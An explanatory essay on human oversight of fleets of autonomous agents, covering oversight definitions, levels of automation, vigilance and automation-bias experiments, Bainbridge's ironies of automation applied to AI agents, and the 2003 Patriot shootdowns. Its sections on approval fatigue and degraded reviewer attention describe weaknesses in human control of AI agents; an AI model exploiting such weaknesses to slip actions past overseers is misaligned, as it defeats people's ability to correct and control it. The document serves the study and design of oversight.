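# Human-in-command and human-on-the-loop: who decides when one person oversees many autonomous agents

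## What it means for people to command, approve or monitor a fleet of agents

In computing and robotics, an agent is a machine or program that carries out a task in several steps and acts on the world without a person directing each step. Examples include a drone that flies a search pattern and a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order and refunds the money. A fleet is a group of many agents that work at the same time and for which one person or a small team is responsible. The person in charge can at least try to follow everything a single machine does, but cannot do this for fifty. People have generally responded either by keeping the decisions for themselves or by letting the agents decide and monitoring them.

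Suppose one employee at a shop is responsible for all the refunds that 50 software agents handle, and the average refund is 40 euros. If each agent settles 12 requests an hour, the fleet settles 600, or one every six seconds.

The shop could have the employee approve every refund. An agent reads the complaint, checks the order, proposes a sum and waits for approval. If a careful review takes 30 seconds, the employee gets through 120 proposals an hour, and the other 480 join a queue that grows all day. The shop can then hire four more people, run ten agents instead of fifty, or accept quicker, less careful reviews. It will probably end up with quicker reviews, because they cost nothing and nobody has to decide on them.

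Alternatively, the agents can pay refunds immediately while the employee watches a dashboard of totals and unusual sums and can press a button to halt the fleet. This removes the queue, but the money has already left by the time a payment appears on the screen, and the employee has to spot the bad refund among mostly good ones.

A third possibility is to write rules into the payment system before the shop opens. The system could block any payment above 100 euros without a person's approval, any second refund on the same order, and any refund to a card other than the one that paid. If one request in twenty exceeds the ceiling, the employee has 30 an hour to review, which takes 15 minutes. But these rules don't limit the total that fifty agents pay out together. If a faulty update made every agent pay exactly 100 euros on every request, no payment would break the ceiling, yet the shop would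 pay out 60,000 euros in an hour instead of the usual 24,000. A further limit of 30,000 euros an hour for the whole fleet would stop the payments after half an hour.

### Three definitions and their later uses

The usual names for these arrangements in European policy come from 2019, when a High-Level Expert Group appointed by the Commission wrote the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The group named three approaches to human oversight, and Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, set out its definitions:

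- Human-in-the-loop is the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system. The group added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable.
- Human-on-the-loop is the capability for human intervention during the design cycle, together with monitoring of the system in operation.
- Human-in-command is the capability to oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and to decide when and how to use it in any particular situation. That includes deciding against using it, settling how much discretion people keep while they use it, and making sure that someone can override its decisions.

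These definitions are looser than they look. Human-in-the-loop requires only that a person *can* intervene in each cycle, so a refund system that pays after a ten-second pause for objections arguably qualifies, although most people who use the phrase mean a system that waits for a person's approval. Human-in-command covers everything from deciding whether society should want a system at all to overriding one of its outputs.

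The European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of the EU, had already called for a "human-in-command" approach to AI in a 2017 opinion. The committee's rapporteur, Catelijne Muller, explained in the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* that people should have technical control of AI and also decide "if, when and how" it enters everyday life. Her point concerns what a society hands over to machines and has little to do with who approves individual actions.

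Later writers define human-in-command in different ways. Kopeinik, Scher and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, place it at the bottom of the scale of automation, with a person actively involved in every decision and under a "very high task load". Their example is someone using a calculator. Yet a page later they describe it as supervising a system's operation and deployment, and they concede that the field uses its vocabulary inconsistently. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) uses the term to mean that people determine the high-level functioning of the AI. New Zealand's guidance, the AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, uses it similarly, to mean that people shape how an organisation uses and evaluates its systems over time. In Gerlach's *Human in the loop* (2026), the person in command sets goals and constraints. Forkast's trade-press glossary, *Human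 in the loop (HITL)*, applies the term to a system that acts with broad autonomy while somebody keeps the power to override it or shut it down, which most of the other writers would call human-on-the-loop.

In the refund shop, the employee in command takes part in 600 decisions an hour on the calculator reading, but may take part in none all week on the glossary's reading.

From here on, human-in-command means that people have the authority to decide whether, when and within what limits agents act, and to withdraw permission. It covers the approval of single actions, which is still called human-in-the-loop. It also covers advance limits, which are bounds that people set beforehand and the system enforces, such as budgets, permissions and forbidden actions. Human-on-the-loop means that agents act by default while a person monitors them and may intervene.

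Setting limits in advance is arguably a form of command. The employee who set a 100-euro ceiling decided that the shop would accept refunds of that kind without looking at them, and that decision applies even when nobody is at the screen. There is precedent for this view in the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI, which, as Griesel and Matschak recount, counted four things as human oversight: validating an output before it takes effect, reviewing it afterwards, monitoring the system live with the power to step in, and building in constraints at the design stage, such as one that makes the system hand a decision to a person. One can fairly object that the employee decided nothing about the 85-euro refund that went to a fraudster at noon. The objection is stronger when the limits are looser, and with a ceiling of a million euros, nobody would be in command of the refund desk.

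### What happens if the person does nothing

By the early 1990s, aviation researchers had two terms that avoid much of this muddle. Under management by consent, a machine works towards its goals but waits for a person's approval before each new phase or critical step. Under management by exception, it does everything the task requires unless someone objects. The Airbus A320 was an early example of management by consent because it would not start a programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enabled it. Apart from that step, the flight computers of the period would fly the whole programmed route unless the crew changed the instructions.

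Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the person does nothing. If each refund needs approval, no customer gets any money while the refund employee is at lunch. With the dashboard, customers still get every refund an agent approves. With the ceiling, refunds up to 100 euros go out and the rest wait, so advance limits amount to management by exception within the limit and management by consent beyond it.

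The test also shows when the labels on a screen are misleading. If a payment goes through after 60 seconds even when nobody presses "approve", that is management by exception. A dashboard without any approve buttons can be management by consent if the fleet halts unless somebody confirms once an hour that it should continue. Waiting is not always the safe default, since an aircraft, for example, cannot stay at cruising height forever.

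*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred management by consent, in which the automation asks before acting. The reason they gave most often was control. Their preference moved towards management by exception under high time pressure, under high workload, and for tasks of low criticality. A refund desk with fifty agents has all three conditions all day. Adding agents without adding supervisors increases each supervisor's workload and leaves less time for each decision, so even a firm commitment to consent would probably weaken as the fleet grows.

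People can also miss a fault in what the machine proposes and consent to it. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (2001), Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter had 30 pilots fly eight descents while responding to air traffic control clearances. In each descent, either the clearance had incompatible goals or the cockpit automation was about to carry it out inappropriately. The pilots often missed the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine's proposal through. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the clearance. This is a problem for the refund employee, who sees a proposed sum and a one-line reason and would have to reconstruct how the agent got from the complaint to the figure.

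Management by exception also makes it hard to decide when to step in. Researchers took air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers through simulated incidents in a future system where aircraft would choose their own paths and controllers would manage only the exceptions. Controllers found early interventions hard to justify because they reduced traffic capacity and added to the controllers' own work, and late interventions were just as difficult. People also tend to check a reliable machine less than they should, a well-documented problem known as automation complacency.

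### Ten levels, and the question of which loop

Supervisory control, the study of people who direct machines without steering them moment by moment, owes much to undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, which are hard to steer continuously because the water is murky and communication is slow. In one system from Thomas Sheridan's laboratory at MIT, the operator entered a short program for taking a nut off a bolt, largely by pressing dedicated buttons. The arm would grip, turn half a circle and pull, then repeat these steps if it met more than a set resistance. While the computer ran the program, the operator could press a stop button or take over with the control stick.

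The 1978 report is best known for its scale of ten levels of automation. In paraphrase:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
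6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if it decides that the person should know.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

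The line between consent and exception falls between levels 5 and 6. Approving each refund is level 5. The dashboard is level 7, because the person learns of each payment after it is made. The ceiling combines two levels: refunds up to 100 euros are level 7, and larger ones are level 5. Researchers later addressed part of this problem by dividing a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and giving each stage its own level. Neither version accounts for the number of machines. The scale describes one person and one computer, but overseeing a level-5 system is a very different job with fifty agents than with one.

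"The loop" is also ambiguous, because any serious task contains several loops. A discussion card for British defence teams, Principles into Practice's *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, illustrates this with the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds a target on radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a chosen volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the target and works out the interception. A human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance to the target, so someone can correctly say that a human is in the loop to reassure the public, or that none is to alarm it.

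"On-the-loop" has the same problem. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use it for a user who controls only the planning of an autonomous system, and reserve "in-the-loop" for one who can start or stop the automation at will. Their person on the loop is more like the employee who writes the refund rules than the one who watches the dashboard.

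It helps to describe oversight by what the person does at each stage. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) applies five supervisory roles that Sheridan distinguished: planning, teaching the machine the plan, monitoring the machine, intervening, and learning for next time. An airline crew is in command while it plans and enters the route, then only monitors for much of the flight. In a company, different people may hold these roles. For example, a finance director who never sees the dashboard may set the spending ceiling, while a shift worker who cannot change it monitors it.

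Being in command of the plan helps only if the machine interprets it as the person intended. Olson describes the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The crew meant to program a glide path of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode and treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. The aircraft hit the ground several miles short of the runway, even though the pilots had made the decision themselves.

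### Five questions for each case

People who run missile batteries, taxi companies and trading firms describe their arrangements in different terms, so it is easier to compare them by asking the same questions of each. Who decides? Do they decide on the plan, single actions, or both? Does silence count as a yes or a no?

The number of agents one person can oversee depends on how much time their decisions take. If *N* agents each send *r* decisions an hour to one person, and each decision takes *t* seconds to understand, the person can keep up only while *N* × *r* × *t* stays below 3,600, the number of seconds in an hour. If the person approves every refund, with 50 agents each sending 12 an hour and each refund taking 30 seconds, the total is 18,000. With the ceiling, *r* falls to 0.6 and the total to 900. This estimate is crude because it assumes that decisions arrive evenly and that the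 person never tires. Experiments on fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise before performance suffers, give a better idea of the real limit. In some settings a person can't review even one decision, because the machine has to act before anyone could understand the situation.

A shop can limit refunds by writing "never refund more than 100 euros" into its agents' instructions, or by having the payment system reject any larger refund that a person hasn't approved. If any of the fifty agents fails to follow the instruction, only the payment system can still block the refund.

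## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor reliable automation

A supervisor who lets agents act by default has to notice when one of them goes wrong. Britain's airborne radar operators had much the same job in the Second World War. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, they watched a screen for blips that indicated German submarines, and they missed more of them the longer they watched. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* points out that they had extensive training and an obvious reason to try hard, because a submarine they missed could attack Allied ships.

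In 1948, after the Royal Air Force asked for research, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments with a deliberately easy task. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step a second, and people had to report when it skipped a step, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes how some people watched for one hour, some for two, and others for half an hour before resting for half an hour and watching again. Detection fell after the first 30 minutes and stayed low in people who kept watching, but it recovered fully in those who rested.

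Psychologists call this fall the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's data, accuracy dropped by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, reproduces results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. In one, detection fell from roughly 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to just above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other.

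Mackworth also tested encouragement on a group who watched the clock while waiting for telephone instructions. After an hour, a single call urged them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. Shalev credits the motivating message, but the 2025 review treats the call as an interruption. That explanation fits the other results better, because a plain rest also improved detection, while warning people to be on high alert at a particular time because more signals were likely had no effect.

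The evidence is less clear when people monitor several sources at once. In one experiment people monitored three displays, and their performance declined from the first signal. In others they monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. The National Academies call this conflict perplexing. The half-hour figure is therefore a rough guide at best for a person watching fifty agents.

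### Why rare failures are the hardest to catch

People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. Psychologists began applying signal detection theory to this problem in the early 1960s. According to the theory, an observer may miss a signal because they are bad at telling it from the background or because they are unwilling to report it when in doubt. Counting false alarms helps to distinguish the two causes. If correct reports and false alarms both fall, the observer has probably become more cautious about reporting.

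People have a sensible reason to become more cautious about intervening when errors are rare. Suppose the refund employee stops 90% of bad refunds and mistakenly stops 2% of good ones. If 60 of the 600 refunds in an hour are bad, the employee stops 54 bad refunds and about 11 good ones. If only one is bad, the employee stops about 12 good refunds and at most one bad one. After a few days of complaints from honest customers, most people would hesitate to stop refunds and would let more bad ones through.

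In 1969, Baddeley and Colquhoun tested how the rarity of a target affects people's reports by showing them rows of six disks and asking them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. As the share of such rows rose from 2% to 36%, both correct reports and false alarms increased. Both tended to fall as the session went on, while people's ability to tell the rows apart held steady. But Mackworth and Taylor had found in 1963 that this ability did decline in several versions of the clock task, and psychologists still disagree about whether it does. *The vigilance decrement* raises another possibility, that people stop attending to the display for a while. The cause matters to dashboard designers because clearer graphics won't help an employee who is looking at something else.

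These findings don't make unreliable agents preferable. If failures fall from 100 to 1 in every 10,000 actions while the share that a person catches falls from 90% to 40%, uncaught failures still drop from 10 to 0.6 per 10,000 actions. The lower catch rate becomes a problem when the remaining failures do much more harm than the earlier ones, or when fifty agents fail in the same way at once.

### Reliable automation and divided attention

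Mackworth's observers mostly only watched, but supervisors usually have other work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, participants steered to follow a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

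The experimenters varied the rate at which the routine detected malfunctions. For some people this rate stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant-rate groups were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions the routine missed than people whose rate kept changing. This suggests that predictability was part of the problem, and that people had decided how much checking the routine needed and stopped revising that judgement.

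When monitoring was their only task, however, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. This suggests that boredom isn't the whole explanation. A person with three tasks has to take attention from one of them, and the natural choice is the one a machine seems to be handling, so "complacency" is probably an unkind word for what happened. A refund employee who also answers the phone is in this position.

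An aid that recommends actions can mislead people as well as distract them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied this in an experiment published in 1999, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They followed a target with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed markers on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges never did, a point that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) stressed.

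Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, while students without it missed 0.18. Psychologists call it an omission error when people overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six. Following such an instruction is called a commission error.

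The students made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Those who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Yet the aid improved the students' performance on average. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

Both ways of overseeing a fleet allow these errors. An employee watching the dashboard makes an omission error by overlooking a bad payment that no warning flagged. An employee who must approve each refund makes a commission error by accepting a proposal that the order history contradicts. Skitka's students made commission errors on 65% of opportunities and omission errors on 41%. The two kinds of event weren't matched for difficulty, so the rates are only loosely comparable, but they give no reason to think that requiring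 approval solves the problem.

### What training, experience and a second person can repair

In a second experiment, Skitka tested two obvious remedies, another reviewer and a warning, with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. In the pairs, both students were responsible for monitoring, although the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to work through. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid. Neither the second person nor the prompt reduced either kind of error.

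Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Students who learned only that they *could* check the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six bad ones. Students who learned that they *must* check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group, but their training had no effect on omission errors. Perhaps it is easier to doubt an instruction on the screen than to search for a problem unprompted.

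In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence or to miss what it doesn't flag. Skitka's training did, however, make some of these errors less common.

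Experiencing a failure seems to be better at getting people to check automation than being told that failures happen. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier studies in which people supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and people could check its diagnosis against the system's readings. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants accepted it in one study and 75% in another. Most of those who accepted it had not checked properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail were more prone to skip the checks. In the paper's own second experiment, failures changed people's behaviour more than a run of good performance did.

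But some people in that experiment looked at the contradictory information without taking it in. A company's log could therefore show that a reviewer opened every relevant page before approving a refund, even though the reviewer missed the contradiction.

An older result complicates the choice between consent and exception. Lorenz and colleagues compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that also carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People using the second aid spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed completely. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two groups worked under different time pressure and that practice had strong effects. Still, some people may check more carefully when they know the machine will act unless they stop it.

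### Bainbridge's argument and its extension to AI agents

These experiments lasted hours, but a supervisor may keep the job for years. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, considered the longer term, mainly in industrial plants with continuous processes. She starts with designers who regard human operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and they also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

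Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a source where little happens for more than about half an hour, and concluded that automatic alarms must do the monitoring. Somebody then has to notice if the alarms break. She pointed out that making operators keep a written log doesn't ensure they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check each decision as it happens if the company bought the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than they can.

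Taking over from automation is harder than monitoring it. Manual skill fades without use, and people recall knowledge less easily when they rarely need it. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which a person called in by an alarm has no time to do. Because operators take over only when something is wrong, the work probably demands more skill than usual.

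The first generation of supervisors can hide this problem because they once ran the process by hand and still have the skills they learned. Their successors won't have those skills. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

Her argument applies most strongly when nobody can simply stop the machine. If a shutdown is quick and cheap, she recommended automating it. A refund desk can usually halt its agents until morning, but the company would still need someone who knows what a normal refund looks like to restart them safely.

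Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person using an agent is trying to do their own work while judging a long stream of plans, tool calls and outputs. As they approve one request after another, they pay less attention to each, a pattern known as approval fatigue. They also get less practice at the work they are supposed to judge.

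They add a danger that the plants Bainbridge described did not have. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback. If a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads fluently, and developers treat the approval as evidence of good work, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next supervisor less careful. They present this as a potential feedback loop and have not measured it in a working fleet.

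The slogan combines two problems, lapses in attention and loss of skill, that have different timescales. Mackworth's observers recovered after a half-hour break, but a break won't restore a skill that someone hasn't practised for a year. The evidence on attention is also much stronger than the evidence that AI agents cause people to lose skills. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and her co-authors rely partly on users' own accounts and on early research into chatbot use.

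They propose six groups of remedies:

- *Strategic friction* makes people think at the moment of decision, for example by recording their own view before they see the agent's.
- *Decision design* saves their attention for actions that need judgement. It includes advance limits and the review of related actions as a batch.
- *Behavioural monitoring* looks for signs that reviews are getting worse, such as shorter review times with the same approval rate.
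- *Training and exercises* include regular work without AI.
- *Workload and scheduling* covers breaks, rotations and shifts.
- *Role design* gives oversight to competent people who don't profit from approving, and removes output targets that discourage scrutiny.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They also argue that better explanations and logs will not be enough, because reading an explanation takes attention that is already scarce. The failure of Skitka's "Verify" prompt gives this some support. They reject the view that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, because it depends on advances that nobody has yet demonstrated. They concede that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace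 surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

### How far the results transfer, and which remedies have been tested

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from students who spent an hour or two at a simulator, where mistakes had few consequences for them, but professionals are susceptible too. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots with aids for handling ice on an aircraft. The aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong the pilots did worse than with no aid at all, often following the advice although the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. Performance dropped more with an aid that recommended an action than with one that only described the icing.

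Failures were also common in these experiments. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed to announce 6% of events, and a company would probably withdraw refund agents that failed so often. People may well catch a smaller share of failures when they are rarer. But a skip of Mackworth's pointer lasted only a moment, while a refund proposal stays on the screen until somebody deals with it. The vigilance decrement therefore probably applies better to a live dashboard than to a queue of approvals, where automation bias is the more direct threat.

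*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of coding agents, is consistent with this. Several participants said they checked later tasks more carefully after they met or heard about a failure, and the researchers' observations supported these accounts. One participant had felt confident about all three tasks in a round, then learned that one task was wrong and began to suspect a trap. Participants checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or when there was too much unfamiliar code to inspect. Their confidence was a poor guide to whether they found the defects.

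People also monitor automation better after briefly doing the task by hand. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people monitor an automated engine display over three 30-minute sessions while they tracked a target and managed fuel. One group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, the handover depended on how well each person had been monitoring. Both methods improved monitoring once the automation resumed. This resembles Bainbridge's suggestion that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, although she wanted to preserve skill, which takes far longer to test.

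Mitchell and her colleagues use the term "canaries" for known mistakes that a company inserts into an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. Canaries are more practical than varying the agent's reliability on purpose, which would be a strange thing to do to real customers despite the 1993 result. The researchers report no measured effect of canaries on the people who oversee agents. The closest support comes from the life-support studies, where seeing the aid fail made people check more, and from vigilance experiments, where people who had trained with frequent signals did better afterwards, even when signals became rare.

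Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. A company might avoid this by telling reviewers that some errors are tests and blocking those payments, but it would still need enough tests to measure how well reviewers catch errors. If the refund employee reviews 30 large refunds an hour and one in 30 is a test, they see eight tests in an eight-hour shift. That is probably enough to identify an employee who catches only half of them, but it would take weeks to notice that someone's catch rate had fallen from 95% to 85%.

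## Air defence crews: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the Aegis system

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The soldiers at the screens had much the same task as the people in the complacency experiments, who had to watch a machine that was nearly always right and catch its mistakes.

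### How a Patriot battery decides to fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control station for the crew. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters. When the radar detects an object, the computer starts a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. It classifies the object by its flight profile and by whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge to which friendly aircraft automatically reply with a code. The crew members then see a symbol for that classification. They are supposed to add whatever they know from other sources and apply their rules of engagement.

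John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises it (management by consent). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (management by exception). In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

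The veto in automatic mode is weaker than it sounds. Engineers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little risk of hitting friendly aircraft. Patriot operates much lower, in airspace shared with friendly aircraft. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. Ballistic missiles also arrive too fast for people to take part in each step. To use the veto, a crew has to notice a mistake and be confident enough to act on it before the launch.

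When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them, and the Army left the war with great confidence in the system. In 1992 he wrote a paper on what automation research implied for air defence, and argued for caution with automatic mode. After the 2003 shootdowns, a member of the Army's investigating team told him that in the paper he had predicted everything that happened.

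### The Tornado and the F/A-18

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to a base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles at the time. Its screen showed the second Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew challenged the track by IFF and got no reply. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they had about a minute to decide.

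They launched. The track was the Tornado, which was just under 18,000 feet up and had begun its descent towards the base. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the two men who died as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

Commanders then wanted a second look before any further launch. According to Hawley, batteries left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning that the batteries should prepare to fire. He either didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired.

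The interceptor had been launched at a ballistic missile that did not exist. As it approached the missile's expected position, it switched on its own seeker and detected a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White, was the third person killed in the shootdowns. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considered the recommendation hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

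A commentary from the think tank CNAS (2026) describes humans as "in the loop" in both incidents. That fits the British account of the Tornado, in which the crew decided to launch. It is misleading for the F/A-18, because nobody approved that shot. The tactical director's order amounted to approval only because of a setting he didn't have in mind. He was directing several batteries at once, so the order armed all of them.

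### What the inquiries found

The RAF's board of inquiry found many contributory factors, many of which the Patriot crew could not have seen from the control station. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, much broader than the Iraqi threat required, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely because of a power fault that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could send encrypted challenges, but it had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

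The board also criticised the training. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats more than they practised recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but they thought a missile was about to hit them.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. The board named three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery isolated. Patriot also operated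 largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack much better than airspace full of friendly aircraft.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days the board examined, and Patriot mistakenly fired at two friendly aircraft, or about one in every 20,000 flights. Patriot fired at only eleven supposed missiles, including those two aircraft, so 18% of its engagements were mistakes. The 18% rate is the one that matters when the screen shows a missile, but a crew that watches the system handle thousands of flights correctly learns to expect the much lower rate. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of major system actions, and expected this to require new software, displays and training.

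Hawley led the human-factors study that the Army commissioned after the shootdowns. It began with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who asked how to establish vigilance at the right time in a job he described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley answered that the Army had given its crews a job that people do badly. They had to stay alert while nothing happened, keep track of a complicated situation they were not controlling, and then intervene correctly within moments. After 1991 the Army had also begun using less experienced crews and training them for less time. The training emphasised rote drills, which prepared crews poorly for cases that the software handled badly. In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its mode.

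Hawley accepts automatic fire against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on approving each shot would be overwhelmed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force went to the other extreme. It took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own specific approval for every engagement. This was strict management by consent, and Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time for it. The restriction effectively took Patriot out of the war, and by luck no more missiles came.

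The Army later added oversight to the decisions leading to a launch and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and crews still made similar mistakes in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### Aegis and the firing key

The US Navy's Aegis system does a similar job for ships. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for autonomous weapons, watched sailors demonstrate it against simulated targets and describes the demonstration in *Army of None* (2018). A crew can choose how much of an engagement to automate. In manual mode, the sailors worked out the shot themselves and launched in well under a minute. In semi-automatic mode, the computer did part of the calculation and cut that time by more than half. In Auto-Special mode, the computer selected the target and fired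 within a few seconds.

The automatic modes follow what the Navy calls doctrine, a set of conditions that the captain approves and the crew enters in advance. One rule on the cruiser USS Vincennes in 1988 marked an unidentified aircraft as "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. This is a form of advance limit, like the ceiling on refunds. When an Aegis ship reaches a new area, the crew runs the doctrine for a while with the weapons disabled to see how it would respond to local traffic.

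The crew also controls a physical key that, when turned to red, cuts power to the weapons so they cannot fire, whatever the computer has selected. In the demonstration, the tactical action officer turned the key to green only when firing a missile and back to red as soon as the missile had launched. After one Auto-Special launch, the crew destroyed the missile in flight. Scharre concluded that the sailors respected the automation but did not trust it.

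He argues that this attitude, more than the equipment, explains why the Navy had a better safety record than the Patriot units. The F/A-18 shootdown supports his argument better than he seems to notice. Keeping Patriot's launchers on standby worked almost exactly like the Aegis key, since in both cases the computer could select a target but could not fire until a person removed a block. The difference was that the sailors knew turning the key would release a missile, whereas the tactical director thought readying the launchers was only a preparatory step.

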